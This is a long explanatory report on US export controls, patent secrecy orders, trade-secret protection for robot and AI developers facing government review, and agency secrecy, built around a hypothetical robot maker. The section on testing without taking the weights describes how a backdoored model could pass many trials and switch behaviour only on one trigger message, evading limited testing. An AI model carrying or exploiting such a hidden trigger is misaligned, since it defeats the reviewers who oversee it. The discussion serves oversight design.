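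The technical details for the actuator would include its torque, speed, weight and operating temperatures. If Fernhill wants to classify the drawings, it should also say whether they help someone develop, produce or use the actuator. According to Bureau of Industry and Security guidelines, the control on most technology depends on the hardware it leads to.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Processing of Classification Requests and Advisory Opinions* sets the 14-day limit for classification requests and gives officials 30 days to answer a request for an advisory opinion. An advisory opinion suits a company worried about a particular customer. Commerce's regulation on these requests requires the company to supply all available information about the parties and the intended use.

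The State Department's procedure is for cases of doubt, according to eCFR's *Commodity jurisdiction*. The department shares the application with other agencies, including Defense and Commerce, and decides each case on the item's form, fit, function and performance. Fernhill probably doesn't need to apply, because it designed the actuator for warehouses with its own money. If the Navy paid for a version that keeps working after a nearby explosion, Fernhill should apply before sending any drawings to Taiwan.

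In that case, asking only the Commerce Department would not be enough. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2010) amended its rules to clarify that companies cannot rely on its classifications as proof that Commerce, rather than another agency, controls an item. Fernhill could therefore hold a Commerce letter giving the actuator a harmless classification and still break the State Department's rules. A State Department ruling settles which department controls the actuator but, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commodity Jurisdiction*, is not a licence to export.

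### Showing a drawing to a foreign colleague

American law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States as an export to that person's country, because customs officers can't stop an engineer from taking home a design they remember. Lawyers call this a deemed export. Seeing a drawing on a screen or hearing a colleague explain it can be enough, even if the engineer doesn't take a copy.

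Commerce considers only the country where the person most recently became a citizen or permanent resident. The State Department is stricter and considers every country where the person holds or has held citizenship or is currently a permanent resident. Neither department counts US permanent residents as foreign persons. Commerce's deemed-export rule covers source code but not the compiled program, so a foreign technician might be allowed to install Fernhill's firmware but not to read its source code.

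If the actuator is EAR99, Fernhill can normally show the drawings to all its engineers. If it then develops a radiation-resistant robot for cleaning up nuclear plants, which entry 2B007 covers, it would probably need a licence to show the Chinese engineer the technology required to build the robot. It probably would not need one for the British engineer, because Commerce removed most of its licence requirements for the United Kingdom in 2024.

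Fernhill could keep the nuclear project's files in a separate folder and limit who can open it. It could not simply hire only US citizens, because employment law generally protects permanent residents and refugees from that kind of discrimination.

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence to export Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to any foreign person, including those in the United States. Rozenshtein (2026) writes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the letter also applied to Anthropic's foreign employees. According to Khawam (2026) in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, the company switched off both models for everyone because it could not check each user's nationality in real time.

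Whether using a model on someone else's server involves an export is an open question, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains. The weights stay on the developer's computers, the user receives only an answer, and Commerce had generally treated cloud computing as a service, not an export. But an answer that explained how to build a controlled weapon part could itself be controlled technology. That would justify restricting some answers more easily than cutting off a foreign student who wants help with an essay.

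Rozenshtein considered the legal authority plausible but the facts unclear. The department lifted the restrictions on June 30 (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*), which left Anthropic with little reason to test that authority in court. Greenberg Traurig, a law firm, advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need to check users' nationality.

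### The current rules on weights and robots

For a time, the Commerce list had an entry for model weights, 4E091. A January 2025 rule created it to cover advanced closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. According to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, the entry excluded open-weight models and closed models less powerful than the best open ones. Controlling those closed models would achieve little because anyone could download a better open one.

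Commerce announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinded the rule on November 19, 2026. The rescission also removed the entry for weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

As of December 2026, no export control entry specifically covers model weights. Sanctions and the rules on weapons and military uses still apply, and Commerce can require a licence by letter, as it did in June. Such a letter is harder to prepare for than entry 4E091, which developers could read before planning a release.

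The November rule mainly covers the computing power used to build models. Overseas data centres now need a licence to use advanced chips if they supply large amounts of computing to companies headquartered in China. Otherwise, a Chinese robot maker could train a control model on American chips in another country without importing any chips. The rule uses the term "Super Intelligence" for AI, following Executive Order 14434, so a company looking for the current restrictions should search for both terms.

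Robots have had no comparable rule. In 2018 the Commerce Department asked for comments on controlling emerging technologies such as swarming and self-assembling robots, but no general control on humanoids seems to have followed. An American company can therefore export an ordinary humanoid fairly freely, while a foreign company needs special permission to sell a similar new one in the United States. This difference makes some sense if officials mainly fear spying and sabotage at home. But they also worry about rivals gaining know-how, and the export rules do little to prevent that for ordinary warehouse robots.

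### How an invention becomes secret

A patent gives an inventor exclusive rights in return for publishing how the invention works. The US Patent Office normally publishes applications 18 months after filing, so the government has to identify dangerous ones before then. During the Second World War, it used temporary secrecy orders to prevent publication. *Invention Secrecy Act*, a history of the law, reports that the Patent Office lifted 6,575 of these orders after 1945 and that nearly 2,400 orders were active by 1951, when Congress made the system permanent.

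1. **Screening.** Patent Office staff check new applications against a list of sensitive technologies drawn up with defence agencies.
2. **Agency review.** The office shows the applications it has picked out to the Department of War, the Energy Department or another designated agency. Everyone who reads one must sign for it.
3. **The order.** If an agency decides that disclosure would harm national security, the Patent Office must order the inventor to keep the invention secret. It continues to examine the application but does not publish it or grant a patent. The agency needs less certainty if the government has a property interest in the invention. In that case it is enough that disclosure might do harm.
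4. **Renewal.** An order lasts up to a year, and the agency can renew it as often as it decides that the national interest requires. Orders last longer without renewal in wartime or a national emergency.
5. **Appeal.** The owner can ask the Patent Office to cancel the order, for example because the invention is already public, and can then appeal to the Secretary of Commerce.
6. **Compensation.** Once the Patent Office says it would have granted the patent, the owner can claim from the agency for losses caused by the order and for any government use of the invention. If they can't agree, the agency may pay up to 75% of what it considers fair, and the owner can sue for the rest.

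Anyone who knowingly breaks a patent secrecy order faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to two years in prison, or both. The owner can also lose the patent application and any right to compensation.

An inventor under a patent secrecy order still owns the invention but can't talk about it, which for a start-up looking for investors may be nearly as bad as losing it. Ferrell, a patent attorney whose clients have received such orders, is therefore slightly misleading when he describes the inventions as taken in his video *When the Government Takes and Hides your Invention*.

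Because Fernhill has a British co-inventor, British filing rules may apply as well as American ones. A company that files a US patent application for an invention made in the United States needs the US Patent Office's permission to file abroad within the next six months. British law also restricts UK residents from filing abroad first if the application concerns military technology or could harm national security. For a warehouse actuator, Fernhill would probably get American permission routinely and need none from Britain. If the actuator were sensitive, Fernhill would have to deal with both governments before filing anywhere else.

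### What an order would mean for Fernhill

Defence agencies use several kinds of secrecy order. The least restrictive is for technology under export control. It lets Fernhill apply for patents in certain allied countries, and discuss and use the actuator in the United States as long as it doesn't export the technology illegally. A general secrecy order is much stricter, because Fernhill would need written permission to tell anyone new about the invention, including the factory in Taiwan.

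A general order could also interfere with sales, since a customer who took the knee apart might learn how it works. If robots with the new knee were already in warehouses, that would be Fernhill's best argument for cancelling the order. It should not start shipping them after receiving the order in the hope of creating that argument.

A patent application is unlikely to receive a secrecy order. The Patent Office receives over half a million applications in a typical year. It imposed 356 new secrecy orders in the 2024 fiscal year, according to figures Aftergood collected in *Invention Secrecy Activity*. Of the 350 from the defence agencies, 145 were the least restrictive kind and 102 were general orders.

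### How many inventions are secret

| Fiscal year | In force at year's end | New orders | Orders cancelled | New orders on private inventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 5,915 | 45 | 8 | 21 |
| 2021 | 5,976 | 61 | 0 | 29 |
| 2022 | 6,057 | 87 | 6 | 1 |
| 2023 | 6,155 | 125 | 27 | 25 |
| 2024 | 6,471 | 356 | 40 | 0 |

The last column counts "John Doe" orders, which cover privately developed inventions in which the government has no property interest. An order on Fernhill's actuator would be one of these. The patent-law video *Your patent sucks* gives a more recent count of 6,543 orders in force and 18 new John Doe orders for the 2025 fiscal year.

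John Doe orders, which are imposed on private inventors, were about 11% of new orders from 2020 to 2024. The total rose sharply in 2024, but none of the increase came from private inventors. The number of John Doe orders has long varied widely. The Federation of American Scientists (2007) counted 53 in a single year.

Agencies imposed 674 secrecy orders in these five years and cancelled 81. In 2024 they cancelled fewer than one in 150 of the orders in force at the start of the year. They may have had good reasons to renew the others, but it seems that the annual review seldom leads an agency to cancel an order.

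### Are secrecy orders fair to inventors?

The government has a good reason to act before publication, because it can't make a published design secret again. A patent application is also unusually useful to a foreign military, since it must by law explain the invention well enough for another expert to make it. The system interferes with few private inventors, and those it affects have a legal right to claim compensation. British inventors are worse off in this respect, because ministers may pay for hardship but don't have to.

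The Patent Office also extends a patent's term to make up for time lost to a secrecy order. This helps if the technology is still useful when the order ends. A better missile coating might still be useful, but a ten-year-old robot joint design probably wouldn't be worth much.

Inventors object that they can't see the standard they have to meet, because the current screening list is not public. A 1971 version, later released by the government, included solar cells more than 20% efficient, so the list reached well beyond weapons. If Fernhill knew that a certain torque-to-weight ratio attracted attention, it could ask for advice before promising investors a patent. Publishing exact thresholds might show rivals what the military values, but an outline of the categories would reveal much less.

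Secrecy orders on private inventions, known as John Doe orders, also face a constitutional objection because they stop people from sharing their own ideas. According to the Federation of American Scientists, nobody had successfully challenged one in court on constitutional grounds as of 2007. That is weak evidence that the orders are lawful, because few people receive one and those who do can't easily discuss the details with potential supporters.

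The physicist Otto Halpern established a right to a hearing over compensation. He had invented a way to hide objects from radar, and the government kept his patent application secret. When he sued, the government argued that a trial would expose state secrets. In *Halpern v. United States* (1958), a federal appeals court ruled that the trial could take place behind closed doors. Every such case involves secrecy, so if secrecy alone could prevent a trial, inventors could seek compensation only when officials allowed it.

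The ruling makes the right to compensation enforceable, but losses are still hard to prove. An inventor has to show what customers would have paid for something nobody was allowed to offer them. Halpern's invention at least had an obvious military use. Fernhill would have to estimate how many more robots it would have sold with a patented knee, and the agency could reply that customers buy robots for many other reasons. Fernhill might also spend more on lawyers than it recovered.

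The case for secrecy orders is strongest for weapons and for work the government paid for. It is weaker for a private invention with mostly civilian uses, where the inventor bears a large cost while the whole country benefits. Paying a start-up when the order begins, and letting a court adjust the amount later, would be fairer than making it wait until the Patent Office finishes examining its application.

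Fernhill could avoid the patent screening by keeping the actuator's design a trade secret instead of applying for a patent. It would still have to follow the export rules, and a competitor who worked out the design by taking apart a robot could legally copy it.

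## How a developer's trade secrets are protected

If Fernhill keeps its knee actuator as a trade secret, the design gives it an advantage only while competitors don't have it. A trade secret is commercially valuable information whose owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. Giving a government office a copy creates another place it could leak from. American law protects such copies in several ways, but some of the strongest protections don't apply to robot makers seeking permission to sell or to AI developers who volunteer their models for testing.

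### What a developer could lose

Model weights are probably the worst thing to lose, because the developer can't recall a stolen copy.

Disclosing designs is a little less risky, because a competitor can already buy a robot and take its knee apart. But Fernhill's drawings would still save that competitor months of work, and they might describe manufacturing methods that the finished part doesn't reveal.

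Supplier prices matter for a shorter time. If a rival learned that Fernhill pays $400 for an actuator that costs the rival $550, it could demand the same price, but the figures would be out of date after a year or two. A competitor could use release plans to bring out its own product first, but the plans lose their value on launch day.

Unpatched flaws endanger other people as well as the developer. Anyone who obtained a list of the known flaws in Fernhill's firmware could attack robots in customers' warehouses until Fernhill fixed the flaws.

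### Penalties for officials who disclose secrets

The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal officials to disclose business secrets they learn through their work, unless another law authorizes it. The U.S. Code's *Disclosure of confidential information generally* applies to officers and employees of every federal agency, and to private-sector staff on certain exchange programmes. The rest of the section, reproduced by the law firm Combs Waterkotte, covers a company's processes, operations and finances as well as its trade secrets. Offenders must be removed from their jobs and can be fined, imprisoned for up to a year, or both.

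The Act applies to Conditional Approval filings and to anything federal employees learn from testing a model. But it doesn't list ordinary contractors, who run many government computer systems, among the people it covers. A company can't sue under the Act, but since *Chrysler v. Brown* (1979) it has been able to ask a court to stop an agency from unlawfully releasing the company's secrets.

### Public-records requests

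Anyone can ask a federal agency for its records under the Freedom of Information Act. The agency may withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial information under the Act's Exemption 4. For decades, many courts applied the exemption only if publication would probably cause the company substantial competitive harm.

In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court ruled that the Freedom of Information Act does not require proof of substantial competitive harm for business information to count as confidential. A South Dakota newspaper had asked the Department of Agriculture how much each store received in food-stamp payments. The trial judge ordered the department to release the figures because any competitive harm would not be substantial. The Supreme Court rejected that test and held that information is confidential at least when the owner customarily and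 actually keeps it private and the government has given an assurance of privacy.

The Court didn't decide whether information can qualify as confidential without that assurance. It also saw no persuasive reason to define "confidential" differently for voluntary and compulsory submissions, as the federal appeals court in Washington had done. That should help a robot maker seeking Conditional Approval, which would otherwise have to argue about whether its application is voluntary when it can't sell its robot without applying.

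The food-stamp case also shows why companies shouldn't rely on an agency to defend their secrets. The department lost at trial and declined to appeal, so a grocers' trade association had to continue the case.

A company may have little time to object when someone requests its confidential information. In a dispute described by the FCC (2025), a company called Skywave requested the unredacted version of another company's application. The FCC gave the applicant ten calendar days to object. The applicant objected in time, arguing that the redacted passages described proprietary technology.

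Vague objections to disclosure may fail. The Benton Institute's *FCC Denies Broadband Data Confidentiality Requests* reports that the FCC turned down dozens of broadband providers that wanted to keep their methods for collecting coverage data secret. The providers had argued that the information was highly sensitive and not generally available to the public. Fernhill would do better to explain how a rival could use each item. For example, a rival could use Fernhill's actuator prices to negotiate with the same supplier.

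The main text of the FCC notice on robots doesn't mention confidential treatment for applicants. Fernhill should therefore ask for a written assurance of confidentiality before it applies, and mark its application as confidential. Both the FCC and the Department of War will handle the application. Fenwick's *FCC Bans New Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices and Power Inverters* warns applicants to expect further questions, and Fernhill would need to protect its answers too.

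A successful application can reveal a developer's plans, because the FCC publishes the models it approves, as it did for routers (FCC, 2026). If Fernhill got approval for an unreleased robot, competitors might learn about it from the announcement before Fernhill was ready.

### CFIUS and the Defense Production Act

CFIUS filings have much better legal protection. The law exempts them from public-records requests and prohibits officials from publishing them, even if the parties withdraw or CFIUS decides it can't review the deal. According to CFIUS, these protections cover draft filings, answers to follow-up questions, and information about any conditions on the deal.

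The regulation reproduced by FindLaw includes exceptions to this rule. Officials may give information to Congress or use it in administrative and court proceedings. They may also share information important to CFIUS's security work with other American agencies and allied governments, but only as far as national security requires and under suitable confidentiality rules.

Fernhill might also need to keep secrets from the investor. For example, its answers to CFIUS could describe unreleased software that the investor has no right to see. CFIUS tells each party to mark anything that the other party shouldn't receive.

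Another confidentiality rule in the Defense Production Act covers information that the government obtains using the Act's investigation powers. Under the U.S. Code's *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel*, a company can request confidential treatment. Officials then can't disclose the information unless the President determines that withholding it is "contrary to the interest of the national defense". Anyone who wilfully breaks the rule faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both.

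This rule could protect compulsory reports from AI developers like those President Biden's 2023 order required. It doesn't cover a Conditional Approval application or voluntary access to a model, because the government doesn't use the Act's investigation powers to obtain either.

It may also lapse soon. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026) extends the Act's general expiry date only from September 30 to December 11, 2026. The CFIUS provisions do not expire, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026).

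### When the government must pay

The Constitution requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984), the Supreme Court held that this protection can cover trade secrets.

Monsanto spent more than $23.6 million on the health, safety and environmental data it gave the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to register its pesticides. The law let the EPA publish much of this data and consider it when a competitor applied to register a similar product. Monsanto argued that this took its property. The Court's ruling on each piece of data depended on the legal protection guaranteed when Monsanto submitted it.

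| Date of submission | Promise in the pesticide law | Could use or disclosure be a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before October 22, 1972 | No express promise to keep the data confidential | No |
| October 22, 1972, to September 30, 1978 | Confidentiality and exclusive use for trade secrets that the company had marked | Yes, if the EPA broke the promise and arbitration didn't cover the loss |
| After September 30, 1978 | Ten years of exclusive use for some data, but much of it open to the public | No, if the EPA followed the law |

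The majority held that the Trade Secrets Act didn't guarantee confidentiality, because the Act punishes only unauthorized disclosure. Justice O'Connor disagreed about the oldest data and thought publishing them would be a taking.

A robot maker seeking Conditional Approval is in much the same position as Monsanto after 1978, because it supplies information in return for permission to sell a product. If the published terms let the Department of War share a bill of materials with other agencies, Fernhill could hardly claim compensation for that. An explicit promise of secrecy would give the company a much better case.

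Compensation also comes too late to prevent the damage. The Court overturned an order that had stopped the EPA from using the disputed provisions, because Monsanto could sue for money afterwards. Money might be an adequate remedy for a pesticide study with a known cost, but it would be a poor one for a start-up whose only important model had reached every competitor. Theft by foreign hackers probably wouldn't qualify for compensation, since the government itself would not have used or released the secret.

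The next table shows how these protections apply to the three kinds of submission.

| Protection | CFIUS filing | Conditional Approval application | Voluntary model access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade Secrets Act | Yes | Yes | Yes, for federal employees |
| Exemption from public-records requests | Yes, under the CFIUS statute | Probably, under Exemption 4 | Probably, if the agency holds any records |
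| CFIUS confidentiality rule | Yes | No | No |
| Confidentiality for Defense Production Act investigations | Not normally needed | No | No |
| Compensation for a taking | Possible if officials break the promise of secrecy | Doubtful without an explicit promise | Depends largely on the agreed terms |

### British law

In Britain, the Freedom of Information Act 2000 protects trade secrets and information whose release would be likely to harm a company's commercial interests. Officials must still release this material unless the public interest in secrecy outweighs the public interest in disclosure. A British company may therefore have to show the kind of commercial harm that American companies no longer have to prove under Exemption 4.

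Information that a company gives in confidence has separate protection if the company could sue over its release. Fernhill's subsidiary could sue the government directly, which an American company can't do under the Trade Secrets Act. The public interest can defeat such a claim too.

The National Security and Investment Act lets ministers omit commercially sensitive details when they publish notice of a final order. But they can share companies' information with other public authorities, including foreign ones, for purposes such as national security and criminal investigations.

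### Safeguards for AI models

Executive Order 14409 calls for "appropriate" protections when a developer gives the government access to a covered frontier model. According to the White House text, these must cover cybersecurity, insider risk, confidentiality, intellectual property, and limits on use and disclosure. The order leaves the details to the agencies and creates no rights that a developer could enforce in court.

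A developer needs a signed agreement. A law-firm article published by Mondaq (2026) advises developers to establish what they will share, who will receive it, and how officials will protect model weights and trade secrets.

According to Axios, the August framework would limit which employees could reach a model, keep models in high-security environments, and require detailed logs of who used them. These are sensible precautions. If weights appeared on a criminal forum, for example, investigators could use the logs to narrow down whom to question. But a log doesn't stop someone from making a copy, and the plan to involve officials from several offices makes it harder to keep the number of people with access small.

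The plan to store models suggests that the government might sometimes hold the weights itself. The press accounts don't mention a deadline for deleting them, who would pay if somebody stole them, or any ban on using the results to take action against the developer.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, so they had a chance to ask for trade secret protections. A smaller developer that joins later may have to accept the terms those companies negotiated.

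### The case for withholding information

A developer who wants to keep weights or source code away from reviewers could reason like this:

1. The information is valuable because competitors don't have it.
2. Government offices can't reliably protect it from hackers or leaks.
3. Officials might use it to take action against the developer, or it might reach competitors.
4. Reviewers could make an equally good decision with less.
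5. The developer should therefore provide the smaller amount and keep the rest.

Many of a developer's trade secrets are clearly valuable. The Supreme Court explained in the Monsanto case that a trade secret's value comes from exclusive access, so disclosure can destroy that value even if the owner still finds the information useful.

Companies can exaggerate how much of their technology is secret, though. Fernhill can't claim that an openly published control model is secret, and the shape of a part inside every robot it sells is only partly secret. A developer may also want to hide something because it would put customers off, such as a camera feed that outsiders can watch. The Court, quoting an older case, accepted that a manufacturer's right to secrecy is subject to the state's power to require a fair description of the product. A secret's value is a reason to handle it carefully, but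 doesn't by itself justify refusing to disclose it.

**Breaches and leaks.** The best-known breach was at the Treasury, which leads CFIUS. In December 2024 the Treasury told Congress that hackers backed by the Chinese state had used a stolen security key to enter employees' workstations and read unclassified documents. The key came from BeyondTrust, a contractor that provided remote support software. CNN reported in January 2025 that the hackers had breached the office that handles CFIUS reviews.

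The public accounts don't show that the hackers obtained a particular company's filing, but the breach still strongly supports the developers' concern. CFIUS filings have some of the best legal protection of any business information the government holds, but that protection only restrains officials and doesn't stop foreign hackers.

In another such incident that year, CISA disclosed that intruders had entered a system it used to collect chemical plants' security assessments and site security plans. It found no evidence that they had taken any data. Companies had supplied this information to make their plants safer, but it could also have helped an attacker.

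Developers can be hacked too, so a government copy should be judged by how much risk it adds. Suppose thieves have a 3% chance each year of stealing weights from a government system. Holding a copy for 30 days would add about 0.25%, if the risk is spread evenly over the year. Holding it for five years would add about 14%. These figures are invented, but they show why a firm deletion date could matter as much as a secure room.

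The evidence of leaks by staff is weaker. Details of the unpublished AI framework reached reporters almost immediately, but the sources could have worked for the companies, and the leaked details were about the framework's rules rather than any developer's model.

The Monsanto case is an example of officials using one company's information to help its competitors. The EPA could use Monsanto's data to save a rival the cost of its own studies without showing the rival that data.

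AI developers might worry more about the "trusted partners" that receive a model after the government. Axios reported that it was unclear who these partners would be, or whether foreign governments could qualify. A large technology company might be a sensible partner because it protects important computer networks, but it might also be building a competing model. Developers have some chance to object because the order lets them help choose the partners.

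Reusing a developer's disclosures for enforcement is harder to condemn. If Fernhill's application showed that the company had sent controlled drawings abroad without a licence, most people would want the export authorities to know. But if every admission could lead to a penalty, companies would have a reason to write cautious, uninformative answers. CFIUS says strict confidentiality encourages companies to file before they close a deal.

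The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 offers a compromise for unpatched flaws. It protects companies from some lawsuits when they report threats and security weaknesses, exempts the reports from public-records requests, and limits how regulators can use them. A continuing resolution extended the law in September (Smith, 2026, *CR Funds Agencies at FY 2026 Levels Through Dec. 11*). Banks, utilities and other industries want the liability protections to continue through 2035 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). Without another extension, the protections end on December 11, 2026.

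Executive Order 14409 makes these protections more important. It directs the Treasury to form a clearinghouse where government and industry find software flaws, confirm them and coordinate the repairs. A shared list of flaws should help companies fix dangerous ones sooner, but it would also be an attractive target for hackers, and the Treasury was hacked in 2024. Mondaq notes that some commentators have questioned the choice of the Treasury because cybersecurity isn't one of its core skills.

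Developers have good reason to worry about breaches and reuse of the information they disclose, but these risks are mostly a reason to handle that information more carefully. The risks justify withholding it only if reviewers can do their job without it.

### Inspection on company premises

Letting officials examine sensitive material at the company's office avoids creating a government copy. Fernhill could put its source code on a computer with no internet connection and let two reviewers read it there. The reviewers could take away their findings but not the code.

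The Defense Production Act already lets officials inspect a company's premises and records. A company doesn't have to deliver its original records elsewhere if it supplies a sworn copy or agrees with the government on what the records contain. Such an agreement could also cover information about a robotics developer's suppliers. For instance, an official could check invoices at Fernhill's office, and Fernhill and the Department of War could then agree that 62% of the company's actuator spending goes to one country. The Department would learn how much Fernhill depends on that country without keeping a list of its prices.

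Britain tried a larger version of this with the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei. In 2010 Huawei opened a centre in Banbury where security-cleared staff examined its equipment and source code under government oversight. In 2019 the centre's oversight board reported serious defects in Huawei's software engineering and said it could give only limited assurance about the risks. The centre had also struggled to confirm that the code it examined matched the software running in British networks.

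The inspectors could find serious problems without Huawei giving its source code to a government office. But reading the code is little use if the company ships different code, so Fernhill would need to let inspectors build the firmware from the code they had read and compare it with the firmware in a robot bought from an ordinary customer.

Inspection works less well for model weights, since reviewers have to run a model to judge it.

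### Testing without taking the weights

Officials can test a model, even a version without safeguards, while it stays on the developer's servers. Such access would be enough for many tests of whether a model can write a harmful program or break into a practice network.

The developer would then have to prove that it released the same model. It could give officials a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the weights, which would change if anyone altered them. After release, an inspector could recalculate the fingerprint on the developer's servers. This wouldn't reveal the weights. The fingerprint would also change after harmless updates, so the developer and officials would have to agree on which changes required another test.

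The government also has secrets to protect, since a company's staff might see any classified tasks the NSA sent to the company's servers. A locked server in a secure government building would be a reasonable compromise. The developer would control the encrypted weights, officials would control the questions, and neither could remove the other's information. This would take more work than an ordinary online test, and someone would still have to make sure the server itself was secure.

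A Fernhill robot may store its model's weights on board, so lending a robot to a laboratory also gives the laboratory a copy of the model. Fernhill could encrypt the weights and forbid the laboratory to extract them. The laboratory could still test whether an outsider can take over the robot or watch through its cameras.

Limited testing is much less likely to find a well-hidden backdoor. A robot might behave normally through a thousand trials and change its behavior only when it receives one particular message. If officials have good reason to suspect a backdoor, they need to inspect the firmware, and possibly the weights, more directly. Limited testing therefore works better as a routine method than as an absolute limit on what reviewers can request.

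### Independent reviewers

A developer might trust an outside expert more than a government office, especially if the expert has no connection with its competitors. The FCC's *Protective Order* (2018) is a useful model for choosing one. Under this type of order, people must sign an acknowledgment of the rules before they see a company's confidential information. The order also defines "competitive decision-making", which covers helping a client make business decisions in competition with the company that supplied the information. Lawyers and experts who don't do this work can be given wider access than the people who set a rival's prices.

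The FCC issued that order in the same docket, or case file, that it later used for the robot listing. The order doesn't necessarily cover Conditional Approval applications, which the Department of War decides. But the Department could adopt similar rules for an outside laboratory that tested Fernhill's robot, studied its code and reported only the findings needed for the decision.

The arrangement would work only if the laboratory could report unfavorable results freely. Fernhill shouldn't be able to choose the most lenient tester or edit the report, so the Department could assign laboratories from an approved list and charge applicants a standard fee. The Department would also need to limit how long laboratories kept the material, because a laboratory that stored the code of every American robot maker would be a better target for theft than any one of them.

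Some information has no good substitute. The Department can't judge whether a supplier answers to a hostile government unless it knows who the supplier is, and a summary prepared by the applicant could leave out a relevant owner. To protect those details, Fernhill would have to rely on the Department to restrict access and delete the records when it no longer needed them.

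## What agencies keep secret from developers and the public

Developers have to trust officials with their secrets, but officials also withhold information from developers and the public. An agency may withhold its criteria (the standard a product has to meet), its evidence (the facts and intelligence it relied on), its reasons (how it got from the evidence to a decision) or its results (what it decided or what a test found). A good argument for withholding one of these may not apply to the others. The FCC, for example, publishes its definition of a robot and names the makers that win exemptions, but does not name those that the Department of War refuses.

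The US review of AI models is the most secretive of the new reviews.

| | In the review of AI models | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria | The capability threshold, and the framework for submitting a model | Threshold: officials, and developers "as appropriate". Framework: companies taking part |
| Evidence | Test tasks, the model's answers and any intelligence | Mostly officials |
| Reasons | Why officials designated a model or chose a trusted partner | No published rule requires officials to give any |
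| Results | Designations and test scores | Developers "as appropriate". The public sees some of CAISI's work |

### The unpublished framework

Under Executive Order 14409, the threshold for a covered frontier model is classified, but the voluntary framework is not. On August 3, 2026, a White House official told Axios that the framework was complete but declined to describe it, saying that things being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". White House staff went through the text with companies the next day. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies among those present. According to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), the order doesn't require the framework to be published, and officials planned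 to give details only to participating companies.

Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, made a public-records request on August 7 and sued four agencies on September 1. In its *Complaint* (2026), the group asks for the framework's text, the terms of participation, the participants' names, the criteria for access and the legal authority the government relies on. It says it doesn't want the classified threshold.

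The White House science office soon released 132 pages, but *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports that almost everything was redacted. On October 30 the Office of the National Cyber Director refused to release any of the 30 other records that officials had found. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the refusal came despite a September agreement with the group. One of the records is the framework itself, a seven-page document dated July 31, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). The framework apparently remained unpublished in early December.

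Officials withheld those seven pages under three exemptions in the Freedom of Information Act. Exemption 1 covers classified information, which is hard to reconcile with what the White House official told Axios in August. The framework may contain a few classified lines, perhaps about the threshold, but officials would then normally have to release the rest. They said they couldn't reasonably separate any part for release. Exemption 3 covers information that another law protects.

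Exemption 5, which protects internal advice, looks like the weakest of the three. Courts generally don't let an agency use it to hide a policy it has adopted and now applies, and officials had already shown this policy to outside companies.

### The pause on CAISI's reports

On June 9, 2026, Amrith Ramkumar of the *Wall Street Journal* first reported, citing unnamed sources, that officials including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross had told CAISI to pause its public reports while the government put the executive order into effect. The officials were reportedly worried that advanced models could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons. CAISI could keep testing models and sharing its findings within the government. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the *Journal* article.

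The pause either ended quickly for Chinese models or never fully covered them. *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, a NIST web page under CAISI's new name, lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released a week after the *Journal* article. In July, CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute jointly assessed another Chinese model, Kimi K3, and found that its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting cyberattacks. Khanna (2026), a letter to the Commerce Secretary from the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, quotes that finding and cites reports that CAISI no longer publishes what it learns about censorship and propaganda in Chinese models.

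In October, Scale AI published a chemistry benchmark developed with CAISI. But the administration doesn't seem to have announced an end to the pause, and CAISI doesn't appear to have published a report devoted to a new American model since June. Americans can therefore read their government's account of the weaknesses in Chinese models, but they depend mainly on the developers and the British government for information about the weaknesses in American ones.

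This may be partly innocent, because CAISI gets unreleased American models under confidential agreements but can download open Chinese ones. Still, a government that wants American AI to sell abroad has an interest in publishing only its rivals' flaws.

### What Ralls won

In most reviews, the company wants to know what evidence the agency has against it. The leading American case on this, *Ralls Corp. v. CFIUS* (2014), concerned wind farms.

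In 2012 Ralls, an American company, bought four companies that planned to build wind farms in Oregon, in and around airspace that the Navy restricts for training. Ralls's two Chinese owners were executives of the Chinese group whose turbines it planned to install. Ralls notified CFIUS only after closing the deal. CFIUS ordered it to stop building, and President Obama then ordered it to sell the companies. Ralls had met officials and answered their questions, but they had not shown it the evidence behind the orders.

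The government argued that the law barred courts from reviewing the President's decision. A federal appeals court agreed that it couldn't review the decision itself, but held that it could hear a complaint about the procedure. The government also argued that Ralls had bought the companies knowing that the President might undo the purchase. The judges replied that Ralls had fully owned the companies under state law since the sale closed, and hadn't given up its constitutional rights by not filing for review before the purchase.

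The court then weighed Ralls's interest in its property, the risk of a mistake and the government's interest in national security. It decided that the company was entitled to notice of the official action, access to the unclassified evidence behind it and a chance to rebut that evidence.

Even under the ruling, classified evidence stays secret, and the President can hear the company's answer and make the same decision again. The parties settled in 2015, so no court ruled on how much evidence the government would have had to hand over.

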